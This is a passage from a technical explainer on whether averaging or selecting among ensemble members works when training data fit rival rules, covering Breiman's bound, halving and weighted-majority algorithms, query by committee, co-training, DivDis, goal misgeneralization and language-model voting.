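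Over all 100 pictures, the strength s is 0.467. The trees that make mistakes all make the same ones, so the correlation ρ is 1 and the bound comes to 359%. The forest's error rate is 40%, so the bound holds, but it is useless because no error rate can exceed 100%.

The developer would probably never see that figure. Breiman estimates strength and correlation from out-of-bag examples, the roughly one third of the training examples that each tree's resample leaves out. These examples also show only cows on grass and camels on sand. If the trees are 99% accurate on them, s is 0.98 and the bound is at most about 4%, whatever the correlation. The bound is valid for pictures like those in the training set, but it would badly mislead a developer who applied it to the new ones.

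#### Negative correlation learning

Negative correlation learning has a different weakness, because its penalty acts on the training examples, where the rival rules agree. For a cow on grass, all three members output 1, so the penalty has no effect, however strong it is.

In practice the outputs will be slightly off, perhaps 0.97 and 0.99, and the penalty will push them a little further apart. This affects the choice between animal and background only indirectly, if at all. Chen and colleagues' version also applies the penalty to unlabeled data, so it could separate the members on conflict inputs if the unlabeled data contained some. Even then, the method is designed to produce an accurate mean and does not require any single member to have the intended rule.

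#### Dietterich's diagram

Dietterich's diagram shows the true rule surrounded by equally accurate hypotheses whose average is close to it. This picture does not quite fit yes-or-no labels. If each coordinate is a rule's output on one photograph, a rule that outputs only 0 or 1 is at a corner of a cube. When two members disagree on a photograph, their mean is strictly between 0 and 1 on that coordinate, so it cannot be at a corner.

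This does little harm when the errors come from sampling, because most members are right on most photographs and rounding the mean usually gives the correct corner. When most members share a rival rule, rounding gives that rule's corner instead.

| Result | Does it hold on conflict inputs? | What that means for the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity decomposition | Yes, exactly | The mean beats the average member, but may be far worse than the best one |
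| Bias, variance and covariance | Yes, exactly | More members reduce the variance but not the bias toward the rival rule |
| Condorcet's theorem | Only if training finds the intended rule more than half the time | A large vote follows the more common rule |
| Breiman's bound | Only if the strength there is positive | Estimates from the training data cannot show whether it is |
| Negative correlation learning | Its penalty does not act there | Members need not learn different rules |
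| Dietterich's diagram | Only if the members surround the intended rule | The average may lie nearer to a rival |

### Averages that serve no member's goal

Even a wrong label is one that some member would have given, but an average of actions may match nothing that any member was trying to do. For example, an agent might stand in a field with a coin ten meters to the east and an exit ten meters to the north. One policy (a rule for choosing the next action) walks straight toward the coin, and another walks straight toward the exit at the same speed. If the agent averages their velocities, it starts out heading northeast, slows down as the directions to the two goals become more opposed, and stops halfway between the coin and the exit, about seven meters from each.

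The ambiguity decomposition holds at every step of this walk. At the start, with a speed of 1, the averaged velocity has a squared error of 0.5 relative to the coin policy, while the two policies' own squared errors average 1. But the agent is rewarded for reaching the coin, and small errors at each step do not guarantee that it will. An agent that picked one of the two policies at random and followed it would get the coin half the time.

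This problem comes from averaging *actions*. It need not arise when an agent pursues an average of two reward functions, as in the CoinRun experiment by Armstrong and colleagues.

A vote always returns an answer that some member gave to each question, but its full set of answers may match no member's. If three members answer "yes, yes, no", "yes, no, yes" and "no, yes, yes" to three questions, the majority answer is "yes" to all three. This helps when each member has made one random mistake, and it is also how the vote succeeds in Minka's problem with the three circles. When the members have different goals, we have no reason to expect the combined answers to serve any member's goal.

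Lee and colleagues tested a version of this with simulated people who labeled points in a square, each dividing it with a different straight line. The ensemble learned from their combined labels. Its average approximated the consensus, while individual members had sharp boundaries. Making the members more diverse improved how well the best-matching member agreed with a person whose labels were not in the training data. The average therefore suits a developer who wants a single compromise for everyone, but not a developer who wants to serve a particular person.

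### Is the best member a fair comparison?

A good defense of averaging in the example of A, B and C is that nobody can know A is the member to keep before any conflict input has a label. It is therefore unfair to judge the ensemble against its best member's error. The real alternative is to pick a member at random, and under squared error the mean does at least as well as that in expectation.

For votes, the reply is only partly right. If the designers had meant the background rule, the vote would have scored 100 and the average member 86.7. A developer who thinks the two rules are equally likely should expect 80 correct answers from either the vote or a randomly picked member. If instead each of the three members is equally likely to have learned the intended rule, there is a two-thirds chance that the designers meant the background rule. The vote's expected score is then 86.7, compared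 with 82.2 for a randomly picked member.

So the vote is the better choice only if a rule's popularity among the members is evidence that the designers intended it. Popularity is good evidence when members differ because of sampling error, since they tend to make different mistakes but agree on correct answers. But if they differ because the data fit more than one rule, popularity mainly shows which rule was easier to learn, and in the cases that worry designers, the easier rule is not the intended one.

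The defender's reply also stops holding once one conflict input has a label, because that label identifies A as the best member. From then on it is fair to compare the vote with A, and a developer who kept using the vote would get 40 fewer pictures right in every hundred.

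## Which guarantees for learning from disagreement carry over to selection

In the example of A, B and C, the vote was wrong on 40 of 100 pictures, and its mistakes did not affect later votes. Suppose instead that the developer learns the right answer after each picture and drops every member that got it wrong. On the first picture of a cow on sand, B and C outvote A, so the vote is wrong and the developer drops B and C. From then on A answers alone, so the ensemble makes one mistake instead of 40.

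### Voting with feedback

This procedure is called the halving algorithm. If one of the N members is always right, the vote makes at most log₂ N mistakes. The vote can be wrong only if at least half of the remaining members are wrong, and the algorithm then removes all of those members. After M mistakes, at most N/2ᴹ members are left. The perfect member always stays, so N/2ᴹ is at least 1 and M is at most log₂ N. The limit is one mistake for three members, six for a hundred, and nineteen for a million.

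Condorcet's theorem needs independent voters who are right more than half the time. The halving algorithm needs neither condition, and its bound holds regardless of how often conflict inputs occur or in what order. Shared mistakes even help the halving algorithm. If 99 of 100 members classify by the background, a plain vote gets every conflict input wrong, but the halving algorithm removes all 99 after the first such input.

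The bound limits the number of mistakes, not the number of labels. A label is useful only when the remaining members disagree, and each useful label removes at least one of them, so N − 1 useful labels are enough. In the worst case, where each of a hundred members differs from all the others on one input of its own, the algorithm could need 99 labels without the vote ever being wrong. If the developer can pick inputs that split the remaining members evenly, seven labels are enough for a hundred members.

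A more cautious system could answer only when all the remaining members agree and ask a person otherwise. It would never be wrong, as long as one member is perfect, and it would ask at most N − 1 questions.

So this guarantee for voting does transfer to members with different goals. It transfers because the feedback gradually turns the vote into selection.

### Imperfect labels and imperfect members

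One false label can make the halving algorithm drop a correct member. If someone labels a cow on sand "camel" by mistake, the algorithm drops A and keeps B and C. Those two never disagree, so a system that asks for labels only when its members disagree will not discover the error. A member that has learned the intended rule will also make some mistakes through sampling error, and the algorithm would drop it at the first one.

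Littlestone and Warmuth's weighted majority algorithm deals with both problems by lowering a member's weight instead of removing the member. Every member starts with a weight of 1, and each wrong answer halves it. If the best member makes m mistakes, as judged by the labels, the weighted vote makes at most

2.41 (m + log₂ N)

mistakes. When the vote is wrong, at least half the total weight was on the wrong answer. Halving that part leaves at most three quarters of the total. After M mistakes the total is therefore at most N(3/4)ᴹ, and it can't be less than the best member's own weight, (1/2)ᵐ. Solving for M gives the bound, with 2.41 as 1/log₂(4/3).

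After the false label, A has a weight of 0.5, while B and C still have 1 each. The vote gets the next two cows on sand wrong and is tied on the third. From the fourth on, A outweighs B and C combined.

Suppose that A is right on 95% of 1,000 pictures, 400 of which are conflict inputs, and that B and C classify by the background. A plain vote gets 400 wrong. Weighted majority gets at most 124 wrong, and probably not many more than the 50 that A gets wrong, because B and C soon lose almost all their weight. Both bounds compare the ensemble with its best member, which the ambiguity decomposition doesn't do.

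HyRe's weights follow the same scheme with a slightly larger penalty. But HyRe sets them once, before use, so a bound that relies on continuing feedback doesn't apply to it.

### Asking where hypotheses disagree

Labeling every input takes a lot of work. Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky (1992), in *Query by Committee*, proposed requesting labels only for inputs on which the members of a committee disagree. Each member is a rule drawn at random from all those that fit the labels so far. The algorithm looks for an input that half the committee classifies as positive and half as negative, asks for its label, and draws a new committee from the rules that still fit.

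In the simplest example, a learner guesses a number between 0 and 1 from answers of "higher" or "lower". The labels so far confine the number to an interval, and a guess drawn at random from an interval of length V misclassifies a new input with probability V/3. After ten labels on random inputs, the expected error is about 0.056. Ten labels that each halve the interval reduce it to about 0.0003. A very large committee comes close to this ideal of one bit of information per label. A committee of two can't find the exact middle, but its queries still give about 0.84 bits each on average.

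In *Selective Sampling Using the Query by Committee Algorithm*, Freund, Seung and colleagues (1997) turned this into a general theorem for committees of two. If the expected information from each query stays above some fixed amount, then with high probability the algorithm reaches an error below ε using a number of labels that grows only like log(1/ε). Each halving of the error therefore takes a roughly constant number of additional labels. The number of *unlabeled* inputs the algorithm must examine grows roughly like 1/ε.

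The proof by Freund and colleagues assumes that the true rule is drawn at random from a known prior. After some labels are observed, the true rule and a committee member then have the same probability of being any given remaining candidate. The chance that two members disagree on a new input therefore equals the chance that one member disagrees with the true rule. This lets the developer measure the expected error rate without labels, by counting how often members disagree.

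The algorithm's stopping rule also uses this fact. For an error below 5% with 95% confidence, the algorithm can stop before querying any labels if the two draws agree on 84 inputs in a row.

The theorem would work very well on cows and camels if its premises held. Suppose the only candidates are the animal rule and the background rule, each with probability one half, and 30% of the target pictures are conflict inputs. Two rules drawn at random then disagree on a picture with probability 0.15, so the first query comes after about seven pictures on average, and the answer eliminates the wrong rule.

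The most important premise fails for heads trained to disagree, because they aren't random draws. On target data with animals and backgrounds evenly mixed, the two DivDis heads differ on half the pictures. Their average error is 25%, since one is always right and the other is right half the time. Two random draws from this pair of rules would have the same average error, but they would disagree only 25% of the time, because half the time both would be the same rule. The DivDis training penalty sets the amount of disagreement, so disagreement no longer measures error. If both heads had learned useless rules, they could still differ on half the pictures.

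An ordinary ensemble fails in the other direction. If every training run learns the background rule, two members agree on 84 pictures in a row and the algorithm stops as if the error were below 5%, although the error on evenly mixed pictures is 50%.

The prior doesn't have to be exactly right. Freund and colleagues prove a version of the theorem that lets the assumed prior understate the true probability of any set of rules by a factor of at most λ. The bound on unlabeled inputs grows by a factor of about λ², but the bound on labels grows only with the logarithm of λ. Suppose the designers intend the animal rule half the time, but training finds it in one run out of a hundred. Then λ is 50, and the algorithm may need about 2,500 times as many unlabeled pictures but only moderately more labels. However, no finite λ covers a hypothesis to which the assumed prior gives zero probability, and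 a fixed pair of heads assigns zero to all but two rules.

Other premises are also hard to meet. The theorem requires noiseless labels, and Freund and colleagues left the noisy case open. Their proof that queries stay informative covers perceptrons (simple linear classifiers) under nearly uniform distributions, not deep networks. Even for perceptrons, simulations by Seung and colleagues found that querying did hardly better than random inputs until the number of labels exceeded the number of weights. In DivDis, by contrast, choosing the right input helps from the first label because only two candidates remain.

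Freund and colleagues also warn that gaining information from labels doesn't always reduce error, which applies directly to selection. Suppose a rule has two separate thresholds, each governing half the inputs. A learner can keep asking about the first threshold and gain a full bit from every label, yet never reduce its errors on the other half of the inputs. Query by committee avoids this because it takes unlabeled inputs as they come, so disagreements about both thresholds arise.

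DivDis lacks this protection because it labels only the most disputed inputs. This is harmless with two heads, but with four, it could use all 16 labels on pictures where heads 1 and 2 disagree with heads 3 and 4. The developer would then not know which head of the winning pair to keep. A developer who trains more than two heads should probably spread the labels over different patterns of disagreement.

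### Why co-training rewards agreement

Agreement can also be informative. Blum and Mitchell (1998), in *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training*, studied web pages, which have two separate views, the words on the page and the words in links that point to it. Starting with a few labeled pages, one model learns to recognize, say, faculty pages from the page text, and another from the link text. If a link contains the words "my advisor", the link model can label the page it leads to as a faculty page with fair confidence, and that page becomes a new training example for the page model. The page model supplies examples for the link model in the same way.

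Blum and Mitchell assume that either view alone determines the label. A page whose text implies one label and whose links imply another must therefore have probability zero. Their main theorem also assumes that the two views are independent given the label.

The original cow and camel pictures fit these assumptions, with the animal as one view and the background as the other, but the assumptions exclude a cow on sand. Blum and Mitchell represent the data as a graph in which a line joins two views whenever they occur together, and everything connected by lines must have the same label. In training, the lines join cows to grass and camels to sand, forming two separate groups. A single cow on sand can link the groups, and then every cow and every camel must have the same label. The training labels contradict this, so the theory can't be applied to data that includes such a picture.

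Dasgupta, Littman and McAllester (2001), in *PAC Generalization Bounds for Co-training*, proved that agreement on unlabeled data limits the error of both models. Suppose that when the second model answers "cow", the first agrees 95% of the time, and likewise for "camel". With a very large sample, the first model's error rate on each class is then at most about

0.05 / (0.95 − 0.05) = 5.6%

Unlabeled data can't show whether the two models have swapped the names of the classes, but a few labels settle that.

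This is because, if the views are independent given the label, only the label can make the two models agree. Dasgupta and colleagues express this in terms of mutual information. One model's answers can't contain more information about the other's answers than they contain about the label, so if two models agree often, both models' answers must be highly informative about the label.

DivDis trains its heads to have as little mutual information as possible on the target data. It reverses the sign because ordinary ensemble members all receive the whole picture, so they can agree for reasons unrelated to the label. Two heads that both use the background agree on every target picture. The formula would put their error at zero, but they are wrong on half of an evenly mixed set. If one head uses the animal and the other uses the background, they agree on 50% of that set. The denominator is then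 zero, so the theorem gives no bound, even though the animal head is perfect. On conflict inputs the two views imply different labels, so heads that use different views should disagree there.

The error bound therefore doesn't transfer to selection. But co-training and DivDis both use plentiful unlabeled data to narrow the candidates to a handful, and then use a few labels to choose among them.

Muslea (2001) combined co-training, which learns from unlabeled data using two views, with queries that request labels for the most ambiguous examples. On 60 text classification tasks that varied how correlated and how incompatible the views were, the combination clearly outperformed four methods that learned from unlabeled data without such queries, and it used no more labels. When two views may conflict, it makes sense to request labels for the examples where they do.

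### How many labels does selection need?

In the paper on DivDis, Lee and colleagues give a formula for the number of labels. Suppose there are N heads, and the best one's error rate is lower than the second best's by Δ. To pick the best head with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to label

m = 2(log 2N − log δ) / Δ²

random target inputs, where the logarithms are natural. If every head's measured error is within Δ/2 of its true error, the best head also has the lowest measured error. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent results is likely to stray from its expected value, puts the chance that some head strays further at no more than 2N exp(−mΔ²/2). Setting this equal to δ gives the formula.

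With two heads, δ = 0.05 and Δ = 0.3, the formula gives 98 labels, far more than the cow and camel problem needs. If one head is always right where the two differ, and they differ on 30% of inputs, the gap is also 0.3. But a single labeled conflict input then shows which head is right, and nine randomly chosen inputs include at least one conflict input with 96% probability. If the developer deliberately chooses a conflict input, one label is enough.

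The formula is so conservative because it treats each head's score as a separate noisy measurement. When both heads give the same answer, the label raises or lowers both scores equally, so only examples where they disagree can affect which head is selected.

The table gives the number of labels needed to choose the better of two heads with at least 95% confidence in a two-class task.

| Situation | Labels needed |
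|---|---|
| General formula, gap of 0.3 | 98, random |
| Better head right on every dispute; disputes on 30% of inputs | 9, random |
| Better head right on every dispute | 1, on a dispute |
| Better head right on every dispute, but 10% of labels wrong | 3, on disputes |
| Better head right on 75% of disputes | 9, on disputes |

The last three rows assume that the labeled disputes are typical of all disputes. DivDis picks the most disputed inputs, and these could be unusual ones on which the generally worse head does well. The general formula requires randomly chosen inputs, so it doesn't cover this method.

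Adding heads requires few extra labels. The formula gives 98 labels for two heads and 185 for 100. A small gap Δ is a bigger problem, since the two best of 100 heads may be almost equally good. With a gap of 0.02, the formula gives more than 41,000 labels. But a developer doesn't need to distinguish between two heads that are almost equally good. By the same proof, if Δ is the extra error the developer will tolerate, the formula gives enough labels to find a head that is at most Δ worse than the best. For 100 heads and a tolerance of 0.1, that is about 1,660 labels on randomly chosen examples.

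### What no bound supplies

All of these results apply to choosing among hypotheses that the developer already has. If every member classifies by the background, the halving algorithm drops them all on the first conflict input. Weighted majority does nearly as well as the best member, but even the best member is wrong on every conflict input, and the DivDis formula finds only the least bad head. The developer can at least notice the failure, because labels on conflict inputs will contradict every member.

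Abdel Sadek and colleagues avoid the need for a list by training a single agent on the levels where it does worst. In one of their examples, a mouse searches a maze for cheese that is usually in the top left corner, so "go to the corner" earns nearly as much reward as "go to the cheese". An adversary chooses levels to maximize the agent's regret, which is the difference between the best possible expected return in a level and what the agent gets, and the agent learns to minimize it. As long as the mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary can keep its regret high by choosing levels where the cheese is away from the corner.

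They prove that an agent whose worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum also comes within ε of the best possible return in deployment, whatever mix of the allowed levels it meets there. The minimum is zero because the agent can see which level it is in, so some policy is optimal in every level. An agent within ε of the minimum therefore has a regret of at most ε in each level, and so in any mixture of levels. Standard training has no such guarantee when the levels that separate the goals are rare. The theorem assumes nearly perfect optimization. In their experiments, agents trained with existing regret-based methods pursued the wrong goal less often than agents trained the standard way, but still did so in some cases.

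The method doesn't require anyone to know the rival goal in advance, but the agent must be able to train on the levels where the goals conflict, once the adversary has found them, and the reward in those levels must be correct. Selection has the same two requirements on a smaller scale, since it needs at least one input on which the hypotheses conflict and a correct label for that input.

A reliable reward is hardest to guarantee in these rare levels. If the reward function mistakenly rewarded the mouse for reaching the corner when the cheese was elsewhere, the adversary would seek out levels in which the mouse went for the cheese, and training would teach it not to. Labels have the same weakness. Taking the majority of three labels can correct a person's occasional slip, but if the person also judges by the background, each additional label will add evidence for the wrong head. Abdel Sadek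 and colleagues suggest that future methods could treat the true goal as uncertain in rare levels instead of trusting the reward there.

Developers may also have no conflict inputs before deployment. They could try to construct some, but Freund and colleagues describe a case where this went wrong. Baum and Lang's algorithm generated images of handwritten characters for a person to label, but many were unrecognizable mixtures of characters with no right label. If no accessible level separates the goals, Abdel Sadek and colleagues say other assumptions may be necessary. They point to work in which an agent detects that it is in an unfamiliar situation and can ask an expert for help at a penalty.

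The halving and weighted majority algorithms can start without any conflict inputs because they learn from the ones that turn up in use, so they also make their mistakes in use. A bound of six mistakes for a hundred members is small if the system sorts photographs, but the bound doesn't measure how serious each mistake is. A developer who can't accept even one mistake has to let the system ask for the correct answer whenever the remaining members disagree, which can take up to 99 questions.

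## When averaging helps even though members rely on misleading cues

In the count of 100 cows and camels, keeping member A was clearly best because only A had learned the intended rule. Training can also produce an ensemble in which each member has learned only part of the intended rule, along with a misleading cue of its own. Their average can then be right about a picture that every member gets wrong.

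### Two wrong answers, one right average

*Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with photographs of dogs, cows and camels. In the training data, the dogs are black and stand on a floor, the cows have dotted fur and stand on grass, and the camels are brown and stand on sand. One model learns to use the animal's shape and the background, and another learns to use its shape and fur. Both classify the training pictures perfectly. Both are then tested on a picture of a brown dog standing on grass.

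| | Dog | Cow | Camel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape and background | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Shape and fur | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Mean | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The grass leads the first model to answer "cow", and the brown fur leads the second to answer "camel". The average of their predictions is right because both models give "dog" some probability, while each wrong answer gets probability from only one of them.

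Selection can't help with this picture. Both members get it wrong, so its correct label doesn't show which member is better, and the halving algorithm would drop them both.

The average is right only if shape has enough influence. If each member gives a score of s to "dog" and the rest to its own wrong answer, the mean gives s to "dog" and (1 − s)/2 to each of the others, so "dog" scores highest only if s is more than 1/3. The members must also make different mistakes. If both used the background, their mean would be [0.4, 0.6, 0], and the answer would still be "cow".

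In this example, both members use the same correct feature, the animal's shape. Lin and colleagues say they chose this for simplicity and that averaging can also beat both members when they use different correct features. For example, one member might recognize dogs by their ears and the other by their paws.

### Why misleading cues can cancel

In Lin and colleagues' theory, each feature a model has learned adds one point to the class it indicates. Correct features always indicate the right class. Misleading features do so throughout training, but in deployment each one's link to a class breaks with probability p, and the feature then indicates one of the three classes at random. For example, the dogs in a new place might all stand on grass.

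Suppose each model has learned two correct features and three misleading ones. The right class always gets at least two points, so a model is certain to fail only if all three misleading features indicate the same wrong class. If two of them indicate one wrong class and the third indicates the other, the result is a tie, and small random variations decide the outcome. Two models with no features in common have four correct features and six misleading ones between them. Their average is certain to fail only if at least five of the six misleading features indicate the same wrong class.

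At p = 0.9, the simulated accuracy was 86.6% for one model and 97.4% for the average of two. (The paper's formula for a single model, 1 − p³/9, would give 91.9%. Counting the outright failures and half the ties gives 1 − 5p³/27, or 86.5%, which agrees with the simulation.)

For a model with nᵥ correct features and nₛ misleading ones, accuracy rises with

t = (nᵥ + (1 − p)nₛ) / √nₛ

The numerator is the average lead of the right class over any one wrong class. The denominator reflects how much the misleading features make that lead vary. If two models have the same numbers of features but share none, averaging them doubles the numerator and multiplies the denominator by only √2, so t grows by a factor of √2. If they share all their misleading features, the denominator doubles too, so averaging doesn't increase t. This is the covariance argument applied to misleading features instead of random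 errors.

The formula also shows when one member is better than the averaged model. With p = 0.9, a model with 5 correct and 20 misleading features has a t of about 1.57. Averaging it with a model that has 20 other misleading features and no correct ones lowers t to 1.42. If the second model has one correct feature of its own, t rises slightly, to 1.58. Lin and colleagues likewise found that averaging improved on the first model in most cases, but not when the second had learned no correct features.

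Averaging two models can help even if neither has any correct features, as long as p is below 1. At p = 0.9, each misleading feature indicates the right class 40% of the time and each wrong class only 30% of the time, so pooling more of these features helps. This differs from a conflict input on which the background is always wrong.

Lin and colleagues measure average accuracy over many possible deployments, and they concede that an ensemble may still fail in the worst one. Averaging makes it less likely that most of the misleading features will indicate the same wrong class. If that happens in a deployment, the ensemble will misclassify nearly every dog there.

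### Photographs and colored digits

The main practical evidence comes from CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. It can classify photographs without further training, or a developer can fine-tune it on ImageNet. WiSE-FT averages the weights of the original and fine-tuned models to make a single new model. Lin and colleagues compared these models on ImageNet and on five other image collections, including sketches and deliberately difficult photographs.

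| Model | ImageNet | Average of the five other collections |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 68.3% | 58.1% |
| Fine-tuned CLIP | 81.3% | 53.8% |
| WiSE-FT | 81.7% | 63.0% |
| WiSE-FT with a less confident fine-tuned model | 81.6% | 64.9% |

On the five other collections, averaging the weights beat the better of the two original models by 4.9 percentage points. The averaged model correctly classified many images that both original models got wrong, as in the dog example. On the sketches, its whole advantage came from such images. On the sketches that only one of the original models got right, the averaged model did worse than the better of the two.

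Lin and colleagues attribute that weakness to overconfidence. On one collection, the fine-tuned model was right only 37% of the time but gave its answers an average probability of more than 70%, so its mistakes had too much influence on the average. They retrained it with two techniques that discourage extreme probabilities, and the last row of the table shows the result.

This is strong evidence that averaging can beat every member outside the training data. It is weaker evidence about underspecification, where models fit the same data equally well, because these two models were trained differently and differed by 13 points on ImageNet itself.

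In a second experiment, Lin and colleagues trained every member on the same data. They surrounded each handwritten digit with 32 colored patches, and in training the color of every patch always matched the digit. In the test, each patch took a random color with probability p. A control version gave all 32 patches the same color, so it had only one misleading cue.

| Test images | One network | Average of 2 | Average of 16 |
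|---|---|---|---|
| 32 separate colors, p = 0.7 | 71.7% | 78.9% | 86.8% |
| 32 separate colors, p = 0.9 | 26.7% | 29.9% | 34.5% |
| One shared color, p = 0.7 | 37.4% | 37.3% | 37.4% |
| One shared color, p = 0.9 | 19.3% | 19.2% | 19.2% |

Networks with different random starts used different subsets of the 32 patches, so averaging them combined more cues. With one shared color, averaging even 16 networks did no better than using one.

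The results for the shared color also suggest that those networks ignored the digit. The color matches the digit 37% of the time at p = 0.7 and 19% of the time at p = 0.9, counting random colors that match by chance. The networks' accuracy is almost exactly the same as these figures, so they had all learned the same rival hypothesis, and neither averaging nor selection could recover the intended one.

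The gains with 32 separate colors don't show that the ensemble had learned to read the digit either. An ensemble that used only the colors could also improve by combining more of them. At p = 1 the colors would carry no information, so combining them would no longer help.

### Rival members and the same dog

Diversity methods such as DivDis, and the later method in *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024), aim instead for members that represent competing hypotheses. Suppose one member uses only shape, another only background and a third only fur. For the brown dog on grass, they output [1, 0, 0], [0, 1, 0] and [0, 0, 1]. Their mean gives each animal 1/3, so it doesn't identify the dog. If a fourth member also uses the background, the mean becomes [0.25, 0.5, 0.25] and the ensemble predicts "cow".

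A single label is now enough to identify the right member, because only the one that uses shape classified the picture correctly. The training data are underspecified for both ensembles, but for the same photograph, averaging works when each member has learned part of the intended rule, while selection is needed when one member has learned all of it and the others have learned rival rules.

It is hard to predict whether the members of an ensemble will learn different cues or the same one. The networks trained on 32 colors learned different cues even though they weren't trained to differ. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Yunis, 2026) describes the opposite result on images that pair a digit with a vehicle, the same kind used to test DivDis and D-BAT. The digit and the vehicle each always indicate the correct label, but in earlier research every trained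 network relied entirely on the digit. Larger networks and ordinary ensembles did the same.

Yunis made the members differ by training them in rounds. After each round, the method found the three strongest directions in each of the network's weight matrices, which presumably correspond to its most important features, and prevented later networks from using them. In early rounds, replacing the digit with one from the other class caused errors on nearly 100% of images, while replacing the vehicle made no difference. In later rounds, replacing the vehicle caused errors on more than 60% of images. The later networks had learned to use the vehicle, though they also made more mistakes on ordinary test images.

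### With two classes, two wrongs stay wrong

The brown dog needs a third class. Suppose there are only two, and two members give the right one probabilities of p₁ and p₂. If both members are wrong, each of these is below 1/2, so

(p₁ + p₂)/2 < 1/2

and the mean is wrong too. The same argument works for any number of members and any positive weights that sum to one. It also works for raw scores. If the wrong class has the higher score in every member, it has the higher score in the average.

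With three classes, the average of two members can be right even when both are wrong, because each member can give its highest score to a different wrong class. If the right class comes second in both, it can still have the highest mean score.

In a two-class task, averaging two members' predictions can still do better overall than either member alone. If one member gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.4, the mean is 0.65, so the average picks the correct class. On another input, the second member may correct the first's error in the same way. But the average can be right on an input only if at least one member is right on it.

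This limit may help explain why selection beat averaging on Pagliardini and colleagues' bird and tumor tests, which have two classes, while averaging won on Office-Home, which has 65. The evidence is only suggestive, because the ordinary cancellation of errors could also explain the Office-Home result.

The proof covers averaged outputs but not averaged weights. Suppose a model has two weights and answers "cow" if their product is positive and "camel" otherwise. One member has weights 3 and −1, and another has −1 and 3. Both products are −3, so both members answer "camel". Averaging their weights gives 1 and 1, whose product is 1, so the averaged model answers "cow". If the picture shows a cow, the averaged model is right even though both members are wrong.

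Averaging weights can do harm in the same way. Lin and colleagues found that in each collection, about 0.5% of all images were classified correctly by both original models but incorrectly by WiSE-FT. They subtracted this share when estimating how many joint errors WiSE-FT corrects by combining features.

The theory also explains why averaging two models' weights can work better than averaging their outputs. A feature that both models learned counts twice as much as an unshared one when their outputs are averaged, but four times as much when their weights are averaged. This helps when the shared features are mostly correct. In one simulation, the models shared four correct features and one misleading one. Averaging weights gave 99.9% accuracy and averaging outputs gave 98.9%, compared with about 94% for each model alone. However, weight averaging generally requires models fine-tuned from the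 same starting model. Averaging the weights of two networks trained separately from scratch often gives results close to random guessing.

### Votes among language models

Lin and colleagues averaged weights or scores, but ensembles of language models often combine only final answers. For the brown dog, this would give "cow" one vote, "camel" one and "dog" none, discarding the members' partial support for the right answer.

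Kim (2026), in *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, tested majority voting with 30 language models on MMLU-Pro, a collection of difficult multiple-choice questions. Across all 4,060 possible groups of three models, the vote beat the group's best member in only 9.98%. That comparison favors the best member, because Kim identified it on the same questions used to score it. When Kim picked the best member on half the questions and compared it with the vote on the other half, the vote won in 18.71% of cases.

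Kim also calculated what an oracle could gain by choosing a right answer whenever any member had one. The oracle beat the best member in every ensemble of two to four models, but voting usually did worse than the best member. Across all the ensembles, voting lost about 1.2 percentage points for each point the oracle could have gained.

That last figure makes voting look worse than it is. Most of those ensembles had four members, and Kim counted every two-to-two split as an error. With two members, the vote was right only if both members were right. Kim warns that the ratio can be unstable and doesn't use it as a main result. The figures for three members are more informative.

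Every MMLU-Pro question has a settled answer in the answer key. The models also differed greatly in skill, with accuracies on the full sample ranging from 49.4% to 85.4%. Unequal skill alone can make a majority vote less accurate than its best member. Suppose three models are right 85%, 70% and 50% of the time and make independent errors. At least two of them will be right only 77.5% of the time. Kim's low success rates therefore don't show that the models had learned rival rules.

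Skill also distorts simple measures of diversity. Ensembles whose members disagreed more did worse relative to their best member (rank correlation −0.667), largely because weaker models disagree more. When Kim controlled for the accuracy of the best and average members, the correlation became +0.292, but this reversal depended on which models were included. Voting also gained less when pairs of members were often wrong on the same questions, and this result was more stable. The correlation was −0.432 after the same controls, but much weaker on hard questions.

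*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) shows that a system that must return one of its members' answers can improve on its best member by at most that member's error rate minus the rate at which all members are wrong together. On the mathematics benchmark MATH-500, 17 models all failed on 5.2% of the problems, so no way of choosing among their answers could exceed 94.8% accuracy. Averaging graded scores can exceed this limit when there are three or more classes, as in the brown dog example.

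How often pairs of models fail together doesn't determine how often all of them do. Suppose each of three models is wrong on half the questions and any two of them err independently. If the number of wrong models is always odd, all three fail on a quarter of the questions, and a majority vote is right on the rest. If the number is always even, all three never fail together, but two of them are wrong on three quarters of the questions, so the vote is right on only a quarter. A large possible gain from an oracle, which picks a correct model whenever there is one, is therefore weak evidence about whether voting will work.

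*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* includes a comparison of 52 models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. At least one model answered correctly on each of the 130 questions that all 52 covered, so a good method of choosing among their answers could score very well. But the questions are multiple-choice, and some models may have picked the right option by luck.

### Averaging forecasts

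*Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) reports better results for combining language models. The study used five forecasters and 113 yes-or-no questions about future events from Metaculus, a forecasting site. One question was whether Discord would announce plans to sell shares to the public before July 1, 2025. Four forecasters used general-purpose models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Kimi K2.5), and the fifth used a model fine-tuned for forecasting. All five received information gathered in advance from sources that predated each question's outcome.

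The study scored each forecast by the probability it gave to the outcome that occurred, using a logarithmic scale on which a probability of 50% earns 0 points and 100% earns 100. If two forecasters give probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 to an event that happens, they score about 85 and −32, an average of 26. Their mean forecast of 0.65 scores about 38. With only two outcomes, averaging can't move the forecast to the right side of 50% if every member is on the wrong side, but it can reduce the penalty for an overconfident mistake.

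Aitchison and colleagues asked how best to divide five forecasts among the five models. The best combination used two forecasts from the fine-tuned model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Making Grok 4 unavailable lowered the best possible score by about 1.7 points, and making the fine-tuned model unavailable lowered it by about 0.6. Losing either GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1. Grok 4 ranked third on its own, but its forecasts differed more from those of the other general-purpose models.

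The study also tried continuous weights. Mixing GPT-5 with Gemini 3 Pro gained at most about 0.6 points over the better of the two, because their forecasts were very similar. Adding the fine-tuned model gained about 2.7 points.

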